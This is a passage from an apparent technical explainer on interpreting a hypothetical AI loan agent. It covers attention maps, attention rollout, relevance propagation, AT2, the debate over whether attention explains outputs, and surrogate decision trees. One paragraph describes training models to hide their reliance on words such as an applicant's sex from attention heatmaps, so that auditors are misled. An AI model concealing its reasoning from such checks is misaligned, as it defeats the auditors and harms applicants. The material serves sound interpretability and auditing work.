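|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The results for random tokens matter most for reading a heatmap, because random tokens have no meaning that could explain the pattern. When the text repeats one token, every position has the same internal vector in the Mistral and LLaMA models, so nothing distinguishes the first token and attention spreads out.

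Softmax is part of the explanation because its weights depend only on the differences between scores. Three scores of −5 give each token a weight of one third, as do three scores of 5. Even when no token in the loan file is a good match, a head's weights must sum to 1. The first token is a convenient place for the surplus because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, the causal mask makes it visible from every later position. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is also much shorter than average in LLaMA3-8B, so a large weight on it adds little to the output.

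Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that gives most of its weight to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it gives most of the weight to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head changes almost nothing. They argue that attending to the opening marker helps deep models by keeping the tokens' vectors from blending together. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors without the opening marker.

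Changing a model's design can largely remove sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function whose weights don't have to add up to 1, and no sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept softmax but added a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the models performed better. Two models could therefore process the same loan file about equally well and produce very different heatmaps.

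Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya averaged the weights over all layers and heads to see how attention falls with distance (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, 2026). In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 places back was 87 percent lower than on one 5 places back. At exactly 100 places, it was 267 percent higher than at 5 places, because that measurement included the start of the text. They excluded that measurement from their analysis.

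A common fix is to leave the first token out of the heatmap and rescale the other weights, which makes the map more readable. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, cites recent evidence that the sink holds global information that affects the output. If that is also true of the agent's model, deleting the first token would hide a real influence. It may also leave other sinks in the map, because sinks can form on punctuation and other tokens with little meaning (Su, Zhang and colleagues, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, 2026).

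### Attention rollout

After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information about other tokens. In the phrase "missed payments", the vector for "payments" may contain information about "missed", so a later head that puts all its weight on "payments" can be using both words. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then accounts for the residual connection, which carries a token's own vector forward, by averaging the attention weights W with the identity matrix I, in which each token has a weight of 1 on itself:

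A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Finally, it multiplies the resulting tables for all the layers together. Each product of weights corresponds to one path through the layers, and the multiplication adds up these products for all the paths between two tokens.

Suppose the text is just "missed payments". "Missed" comes first, so it can attend only to itself. In layer 1, "payments" has weights of 0.6 on "missed" and 0.4 on itself, and in layer 2 these weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

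- Layer 1 with the residual connection: ½(0.6, 0.4) + ½(0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)
- Layer 2 with the residual connection: ½(0.2, 0.8) + ½(0, 1) = (0.1, 0.9)
- Rollout: 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.37, 0.63)

A heatmap of layer 2 alone would give "missed" 0.2, while rollout gives it 0.37, mostly from information added to "payments" in layer 1. Without the residual connections it would be 0.68, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of an equal split. In a real model, the heads' output may be much smaller or larger than the vector it is added to.

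Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each original token. In the example, "missed" gets 0.4 and "payments" 0.7. These don't add up to 1, because the two calculations can use the same pipe. Flow takes far longer to compute for long texts.

In their verb experiment, Abnar and Zuidema compared each method's ranking of the tokens with the effect of blanking out one token at a time. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow were clearly better than raw attention here, but on a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, neither had a correlation above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure.

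Abnar and Zuidema's models had no causal mask, and they warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that do, as the loan agent's language model would. Suppose that model had 32 layers, and in each one "payments" gave a weight of 0.2 to "missed" and 0.8 to itself. Rollout would assign 97 percent to "missed", because the first token draws only on itself and every layer passes it a bit more. Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

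Rollout also uses only attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. For this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to models that predict a number from a set of features, treats the result as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

### Value vectors, gradients and relevance

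Several methods add the information that attention weights lack. The simplest multiplies each weight by the length, or norm, of the value vector after the head's final transformation. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which counts twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) applied this to BERT, an older language model, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that separate paragraphs had very large weights but short vectors, so they contributed little. Frequent words also tended to have short vectors. But a vector's length doesn't show its direction, so a long vector could either raise or lower the logit for "decline".

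**Gradients** add direction by measuring how much the logit for "decline" would change if an attention weight changed slightly. In the worked example, the gradients are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5, and multiplying them by the weights gives exactly the contributions in the table. A map for "approve" would have different gradients and so different colours, whereas a plain attention map is the same for both words. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores for each head and removes negative contributions. In a loan file, this could hide the passages that counted against declining.

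**Relevance propagation** starts with the logit and divides it backwards through the model, one layer at a time, until each input token has a share. At an ordinary step, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution. If a value of 4 inside the model is the sum of 3 from one input and 1 from another, and its relevance is 0.8, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

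Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies weights by values, and both come from the text. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, gives half to the values and half to the weights. It then passes the weights' half back through softmax to the attention scores:

relevance of score i = zᵢ × (Rᵢ − wᵢ × ΣR)

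Here zᵢ is the score, wᵢ the weight, Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, and ΣR the total relevance of the weights. In the worked example, the three contributions add up to 0.601. CP-LRP gives the value vectors 0.067, 0.489 and 0.045. AttnLRP gives them half of those amounts, and gives the attention scores −0.33 for "Applicant", 0.17 for "missed" and 0 for "months". The negative relevance makes sense because a higher score for "Applicant" would take weight away from "missed" and make "decline" less likely. The relevance of the scores doesn't add up to the half that AttnLRP passes to them, and the method assigns the difference to a constant term.

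AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass through the model, a standard step in training, while KernelSHAP needs many model runs. But AttnLRP's results depend partly on how a programmer wrote the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, splitting the relevance equally at each step assigns 6 to the 2, 6 to the 3 and 12 to the 4. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Setting any one of the three inputs to zero would change the product by 24.

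You et al. also found that CP-LRP agreed better with the effect of removing single tokens, although AttnLRP does better on some other tests. *Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap in earlier versions of relevance propagation, which ignored the part of the model that encodes each token's position.

### Access to the weights

Anyone who runs an open model can get its attention weights. The documentation for Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library for such models, lists the weights as an optional output, but whether the library returns them depends on which attention code the model uses. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several options, including fast versions that process the calculation in small blocks. In *Help me understand output_attentions*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer found that two of the fast versions wouldn't return the weights but the slower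 "eager" version would.

A lender can work around this by saving the exact tokens the agent read and wrote, then running them through the same model again in the slower mode. The agent doesn't have to make the decision again, because the text is already fixed. Value norms also require access to the model's internal vectors, and gradients and relevance propagation require a backward pass.

Providers of closed models have generally returned text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. A lender that uses such a model should check the current documentation, but it will probably be unable to draw an attention map. Running an open model on the same loan file would only show the open model's attention, and that model may process the file differently. The lender can still use ablation, which means removing part of the input, such as one bank statement, and checking whether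 the output changes.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

Attention maps are most useful for narrow questions about where a piece of text came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that identified "retrieval heads", attention heads that mainly copy information from the text the model was given. When the agent writes "45", the weights of such a head could point to the lines in the bank statements that the agent used.

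To find the right heads, Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2, which learns from ablations how much to rely on each one. They removed random parts of the input from a set of training examples and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. AT2 then gives each head a coefficient, chosen so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts those changes:

score of a passage = Σ (coefficient of head h × attention of head h to the passage)

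The attention to a passage is the sum over its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Once AT2 has learned the coefficients for a model, scoring a new answer requires no further ablations. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that run many ablations for each answer, and several times faster. Simply averaging all the heads was sometimes quite inaccurate.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to provide citations for a model's answers and to trace its final answers back to its written reasoning. They also used the scores to delete unimportant passages before the model answered a question, which improved the answers. Attention weights are also used outside text. The software for Whisper, a speech recognition model, uses them to work out when each word was spoken, and the forum question about attention code came from someone working with that model.

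For the loan agent, AT2 could rank the lines of the bank statements by their influence on the figure 45. If the repaid loan came near the top, a reviewer could check that line and see that the debt no longer existed.

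## Tests of whether attention explains a language model's output

If a heatmap shows strong attention to the line about the repaid loan, a reviewer will probably conclude that this line led the agent to write 45. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights support such conclusions. The early experiments used small text classifiers that work quite differently from the agent's model. More recent experiments use larger language models and either remove parts of the input or change the attention weights to see whether and how the output changes.

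### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this on tasks such as classifying film reviews and hospital notes, and answering questions about news articles.

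Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer near the end combines these vectors into a weighted average, which a final layer turns into a prediction.

They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column of the table gives results for a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours.

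| Texts | Attention and gradients (BiLSTM) | Attention and leave-one-out (BiLSTM) | Attention and gradients (simpler model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, predicted negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sports posts, predicted baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, predicted diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that just over two thirds of word pairs were in the same order, compared with half by chance. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement was better in the simpler model because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the surrounding words. Attention to "was" may therefore pass on the effect of "waste".

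To test the other property, they kept the trained model and the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. One film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high attention weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave 0.01.

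They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was notes about patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in those notes largely determine it.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores don't give the true explanation of a model's output either. Unimportant words also add noise to τ, so agreement on the top few words could be better than the table suggests. But noise alone doesn't explain the results, since gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

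### A reply and four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but argued that the search for alternative weights was too easy. A classifier with two categories reduces a text to one number, and many sets of weights can produce the same number. Suppose a text has three words whose vectors would give scores of 1, 2 and 3 at full weight. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives 2, and so does putting half on each of the others. The two heatmaps highlight entirely different words, but the prediction is the same. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which allows far more alternatives.

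Jain and Wallace also chose the alternative weights separately for each text and overrode the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that they considered more informative.

**Equal weights.** They trained the same BiLSTM with all attention weights fixed at the same value. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news datasets. They dropped both news datasets because a model that does nearly as well without learned attention weights is a poor test of whether attention explains its output. One of the two was the set of sports posts, which had the lowest correlations in the table.

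**Random seeds.** Across eight models trained identically except for their random starting values, attention weights varied little on short sentences from film reviews but a lot on notes about patients without diabetes. Finding very different weights for those patients is therefore less surprising than it first seems.

**A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to make the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention as different as possible. Its training loss was

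difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. With λ at 0.001, the adversary for film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. The distance between their attention weights averaged 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.693. So a properly trained model can make equally good predictions with very different attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the original search had exaggerated how easy this is.

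**Guiding a simpler model.** They used the attention weights from each BiLSTM as fixed weights in a network that processes each word on its own. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews | Short review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
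| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights were the best guide on all three datasets. On a fourth, about types of anaemia, the adversary's weights did equally well.

These results show that trained attention contains real information about which words are useful for the task. They don't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because the test measures how well another network can use the attention weights. The adversary for film reviews was as accurate as the original, but its weights made the simple network less accurate. Its recurrent layers had probably moved the relevant information into the vectors of other words, so a heatmap would have highlighted those words instead of the ones the information came from.

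Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention may provide a plausible rationale, but their adversarial models are a reason for caution if someone wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

### Attention or input attribution

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered has no good reason to use attention, since methods designed for this purpose already exist. Gradients, relevance propagation and deleting words all account for the whole computation from input to output. An attention weight describes only one step, and by then each word's vector may already contain information from other words. Attention weights are easy to obtain, but so is a gradient, which takes only one line of code and one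 backward pass.

They also point out that researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, using them directly would be simpler.

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A lender could do the same with words that reveal an applicant's sex, and an auditor who checked the attention heatmap would see little sign that the model used them.

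Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge weaknesses in the alternatives to attention. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, which is also the main objection to marginal sampling. A list of scores for individual words cannot fully explain a deep network because it leaves out how the words combine.

### From BiLSTMs to transformers

The 2019 results don't transfer directly to current language models. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent layers already carry information between words, so the model can often work without attention. A transformer has no recurrent layers, so it needs attention to carry that information. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that equal attention weights made translation models much worse, while random weights had little effect on text classifiers.

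Mixed vectors are probably a bigger problem in a transformer because it has many attention layers. It also has no single set of weights to test.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared attention with other attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used each method to rank the input tokens, then measured the probability of the correct next token, first with the top-ranked tokens blanked out and then with only those tokens kept. If the method ranks tokens well, the probability should fall in the first case and be preserved in the second. The score is the second result minus the first, combined over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

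| Method | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Plain gradients | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. Average attention did better than integrated gradients on facts and reading comprehension, and about as well on film reviews. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2020 advice. Rollout did much worse than the plain average it was meant to improve on.

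The setup helped attention somewhat. The researchers left special tokens out of the ranking for facts, and on the other tasks they blanked out only tokens within the passage or review, so an attention sink at the start of the text couldn't rank first. The best method in the table is also the researchers' own.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examined 60 mistakes by language models, also found that gradients did poorly. Changing the tokens ranked highest by relevance propagation fixed every mistake, but changing those ranked highest by plain gradients left some unfixed. The general case for input attribution may still be right, but the choice of method matters.

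Comparisons like these can also favour a method that gives nearly every token a high score. Some tests keep each token with a probability that depends on its score, so such a method keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text.

### Calibrating attention against ablations

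AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head from ablations, so it doesn't assume that a high attention weight means a large influence. To train it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated each of 2,000 texts 32 times, giving each token a 50 percent chance of being hidden from all the attention heads. Every head started with the same coefficient, which amounts to average attention. The researchers then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining tokens and the log odds of the model's original answer.

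They used two measures to evaluate the scores. The **top-k drop** tests whether a method finds the most important parts of a text:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full text) − log p(answer | text without the k highest-scoring parts)

Suppose the loan agent's model gives "45" a probability of 0.80 with the full bank statements and 0.10 without the five highest-scoring lines. The top-5 drop is ln 0.80 − ln 0.10 = 2.08. A method that picked five irrelevant lines would produce a drop near zero.

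The **linear datamodeling score** tests all the scores, including those of less important parts. It removes random parts of the text many times and predicts each result by adding up the scores of the parts that remain. The measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose the line about the repaid loan has a score of 3, the salary 1 and the rent 0:

| Lines kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability of "45" |
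|---|---|---|
| Loan and salary | 4 | 0.70 |
| Loan and rent | 3 | 0.75 |
| Salary and rent | 1 | 0.20 |
| Rent | 0 | 0.10 |

The predicted order is right except for the top two rows, which gives a score of 0.8. A perfect order would give 1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on a small reasoning model, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on both measures. Even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly, AT2 did about as well as running many ablations per text. Average attention's good result on Llama therefore may not hold for other models.

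The coefficients also worked nearly as well when the training texts came from a general dataset instead of the task itself. This matters for lenders that don't have thousands of suitable loan files to train on.

Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a text takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Ablation takes at least 32 runs per text to reach similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less computation in total after about 2,000 texts.

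The researchers tested the deletion of unimportant passages on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. Across 4,000 questions, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per question. This result is useful evidence because AT2 learned to predict the effects of ablations, and the quality of an answer doesn't depend on how accurate those predictions are.

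A lender should be careful about shortening loan files this way, though, because AT2 estimates which passages the model used, not which it should have used. If the agent overlooked the page showing that the loan was repaid, that page could get a low score and be missing from the shortened file used in the second attempt.

AT2 also can't represent two lines that matter only in combination, because it adds up separate scores. The attention weights are the same whichever next word the software picks, so some highlighted lines may have counted in favour of approval even if the agent wrote "decline". In conversations with many steps, a single round of scoring often traces the output only as far as the agent's own earlier summaries. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) found in *Tokengeist* that a single round recovered only 11 to 38 percent of the original sources.

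### What happens when attention changes

Removing text shows whether the text affects a model's output, but not whether the attention it receives does. Dangal and Shakya tested the effect of attention by increasing the attention to function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They suspected that these words help a model carry information forward through a text. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions worsened the prediction of a later word more than replacing random content words did at 16 of 21 distances.

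Researchers added a fixed amount, up to 2, to the attention score of every function word in all layers and heads. At the highest setting, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. If attention determined how much these words contributed, the models should have lost less information over distance.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
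| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining it. In their view, function words contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through how much attention they receive. This fits the earlier finding that a large weight on a short value vector adds little to the output.

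The evidence is limited, however. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and both LLaMA models had only two seeds. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may have been much smaller at the distances where they found no benefit. Even at five tokens, the increase was modest. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before softmax rescales the weights, but the rescaling removed most of this effect. The experiment also changed every head at once, so it provides little evidence about individual heads.

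Dangal and Shakya also argue, less convincingly, that the loss of attention with distance didn't predict how well the models picked out an invented name from four candidates. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B had lost the least attention and succeeded most often (84 percent), followed by LLaMA-3.2-1B (58.5 percent) and GPT-2 (10 percent), which had lost the most. One would expect this order if attention mattered, but the models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't settle the question.

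### Finding the heads that matter

Two other 2026 papers support testing heads individually. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) estimated how translations would change if particular heads paid more attention to particular relations between words. Across 50 language phenomena and four models, the average attention a head gave to a relation didn't necessarily match its effect on performance. They suggest that several heads learn to do the same job, so a head can attend strongly to the right word without being needed. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces heads with short programs that imitate them and checks how the model's behaviour changes, without interpreting the weights at all.

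*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for ranking a model's internal parts, such as attention heads and feed-forward networks, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. One method replaces a part's output with its output for a different input and measures the effect. This is reliable but needs a separate run for each part. Gradients cover all the parts in one backward pass but can miss parts that matter.

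One paper introduces a method that learns a ranking of a model's parts by keeping a random number of the top parts at each training step and replacing the rest. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, where the next best entry scored 1.95. Its results differed from those of the weaker gradient methods much more for feed-forward networks than for attention heads. A developer can therefore be somewhat more confident about which heads matter, but an attention map leaves out the feed-forward networks, where the choice of method makes more difference.

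Some rankings also carried over between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same two heads ranked highly for addition, subtraction and calculations with months. This gives some support to AT2's assumption that a head useful for tracing one answer will be useful for others.

### When attention counts as evidence

An attention map that weights every head equally is a reasonable source of guesses about why an agent made a decision, but a lender shouldn't use it as evidence. The map is much stronger evidence if someone has calibrated the head weights against ablations on the same model and then tested the map on that decision.

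For the loan agent, this could work as follows:

1. An analyst trains AT2's coefficients on the agent's language model and checks them on loan files that weren't used for training.
2. AT2 scores the lines of the applicant's bank statements for the figure 45, and the line about the repaid loan comes first.
3. The analyst removes that line and measures the probability of "45" again. Using the probability avoids mistaking a random change in the agent's wording for an effect.
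4. As a comparison, the analyst removes a few lines with low scores, one at a time.

If the probability of "45" falls sharply only when the loan line is missing, and "25" becomes the likely answer, the analyst has good evidence that this line caused the error. If nothing changes, the map may be wrong, or the same loan may appear elsewhere in the file. Removing every mention of the loan at once would show which is the case.

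The analyst could skip attention for a short file and remove each line in turn. A 1,000-line file would need 1,000 runs, and many more to test combinations, so attention is useful for choosing which few lines to remove.

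## How a global surrogate model is built

SHAP values and attention maps mostly explain one decision at a time. A lender that also wants to know how its loan agent treats applicants in general can train a global surrogate model on the agent's decisions over many applications. LIME fits a surrogate too, but only around a single case. Engineers also use "surrogate" for any fast approximation of a computationally intensive simulation, according to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025). Some of those approximations are neural networks, which would not work as explanations.

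### Decision boundaries

On a chart with the number of missed payments on one axis and the loan-to-income ratio (the loan divided by annual income) on the other, each application is a point. The decision boundary is the line between the applications the agent approves and those it declines. With more than two features, the line becomes a surface, which is hard to draw but still separates approvals from declines.

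A surrogate replaces this boundary with a simpler one. A decision tree usually tests one feature at a time, so its boundary consists of straight pieces parallel to the axes. Suppose the agent allows a slightly smaller loan with every missed payment. The tree then needs a separate loan limit for each number of missed payments, so it needs many splits and its boundary looks like a staircase. A linear model could follow the slope with one line, but it couldn't follow a corner or a bend.

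### The procedure

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the basic procedure with an example from car insurance: train a complex model, calculate its predictions for a second dataset, and train a readable model on those predictions. For a loan agent that is already in use, an analyst would do the following:

1. Choose the inputs, usually past applications. The surrogate will describe the agent only for cases like these. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied an agent that switches connections in a simulated power grid. They used only moments when at least one line was carrying more than 85 percent of its limit, so calm periods didn't dominate the data.
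2. Run the agent on each input and record its decision. If the decision varies between runs, record the most common one. Dmitruka and Freivalds instead recorded three randomly drawn actions for each state, so the same state could appear with conflicting labels. They suspect that this is why a forest of 100 trees matched the agent's preferred action less often than a single tree did (63.3 against 78.3 percent).
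3. Choose a type of readable model, such as a decision tree, a rule list or an additive model.
4. Fit the model to the recorded decisions, not to whether the borrowers repaid.
5. Limit its size, for example to ten leaves, which are the end points of a tree.
6. Test it on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to 100,000 recorded actions of simulated drones and tested them on another 20,000.

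The surrogate tree should be fitted to the agent's decisions, because a tree fitted to repayments would be a rival credit model. Suppose the agent declines people who have recently changed jobs, although they repay as reliably as anyone else. A tree fitted to the agent's decisions could reveal this mistake, while one fitted to repayments would ignore job changes. The lender also has no repayment data for the people it declined. The two approaches differ only slightly in code. An example in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a neural network, replaces the original labels with the network's predictions and fits a tree with a maximum depth of three.

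Fitting a surrogate to the correct labels instead of the model's decisions sometimes has little effect on the result. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used short rules to imitate language models that classify texts, for example as toxic or not. On 281 texts that the language models had misclassified, rules fitted to the models' decisions reproduced 66.2 percent of the mistakes. Rules with weights refitted to the correct labels still reproduced 63.7 percent. However, both sets of rules used the same variables, which Gao and colleagues had selected using the models' decisions.

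A larger surrogate can usually match the agent more closely but is harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) presents this balance as a single quantity to minimise, which in words is

mismatch with the system + λ × complexity of the surrogate

Complexity can be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much it counts. If mismatch is the share of decisions that differ and complexity is the number of leaves, then at λ = 0.002 an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 20 of 10,000 decisions.

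Constructing an optimal tree is NP-complete, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Most software therefore picks one split at a time and doesn't revisit it, although researchers have published several exact algorithms since 2017. If the original model is a collection of trees, another option is to convert it exactly into a single tree. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that builds such "born-again trees", which give the same output as the collection for every possible input. The smallest born-again tree is also hard to find, and it may be too large to read.

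### A worked tree

Suppose an analyst has recorded 10,000 of the loan agent's decisions, of which 600 were declines. These numbers are invented. To choose the first split, the software tries many features and cut-offs and measures how mixed the decisions are in the resulting groups. A common measure is Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − (share declined)² − (share approved)²

It is 0 if all decisions in a group are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. For all 10,000 cases it is 1 − 0.06² − 0.94² = 0.113. The best split turns out to be three or more missed payments:

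| Group | Cases | Declines | Share declined | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 0.113 |
| Three or more missed payments | 800 | 440 | 55% | 0.495 |
| Fewer than three | 9,200 | 160 | 1.7% | 0.034 |

The group with three or more missed payments is more mixed than the full set, but it contains only 8% of the cases. Weighting each group by its share of the cases gives 0.08 × 0.495 + 0.92 × 0.034 = 0.071, so the split reduces the impurity from 0.113 to 0.071. If splitting at a loan-to-income ratio of 0.4 instead separated 3,000 cases with 420 declines from 7,000 cases with 180, the impurity would only fall to 0.107, so the software would split on missed payments.

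Within the group of 800, the best split is a loan-to-income ratio above 0.4. The agent declined 350 of the 500 applicants above this level and 90 of the 300 at or below it. This reduces the overall impurity to 0.065. If the analyst stops here and gives each leaf its most common decision, the tree amounts to three rules:

- If the applicant has three or more missed payments and a loan-to-income ratio above 0.4, decline.
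- If the applicant has three or more missed payments and a loan-to-income ratio of 0.4 or less, approve.
- If the applicant has fewer than three missed payments, approve.

The cut-offs 3 and 0.4 are the values that best separated these decisions, and they may not appear in the agent's instructions. Another sample of applications might give 0.38 or 0.43 instead of 0.4.

### TREPAN and extra examples

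Ordinary tree software runs short of data as a tree grows. In the worked tree, the second split was based on only 800 cases, and any further split in that branch would have at most 500. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that avoids this problem. Because the labels come from a model, TREPAN can make up new cases and run the model to label them. In the paper's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split. For the second split in the worked tree, it would generate at least 200 more applications with three or more missed payments and record the agent's decision on each.

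TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so the new cases can combine values that rarely occur together. Marginal sampling in SHAP has the same weakness.

The algorithm also adds detail where it will help most. It scores each unfinished branch as

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases for which the tree already gives the model's decision. After the first split in the worked tree, the branch with three or more missed payments scores 0.08 × 0.45 = 0.036, and the much larger branch scores 0.92 × 0.017 = 0.016. TREPAN would therefore split the smaller branch next.

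A split in TREPAN can be an "m-of-n" test, which requires at least m of n conditions to hold. For example, it might require at least two of these three: three or more missed payments, a loan-to-income ratio above 0.4, and less than a year in the current job. An ordinary decision tree would need several splits to express the same test.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on neural networks for four tasks and limited each tree to 15 splits. They compared these trees with ones that C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, learned from the original data.

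| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
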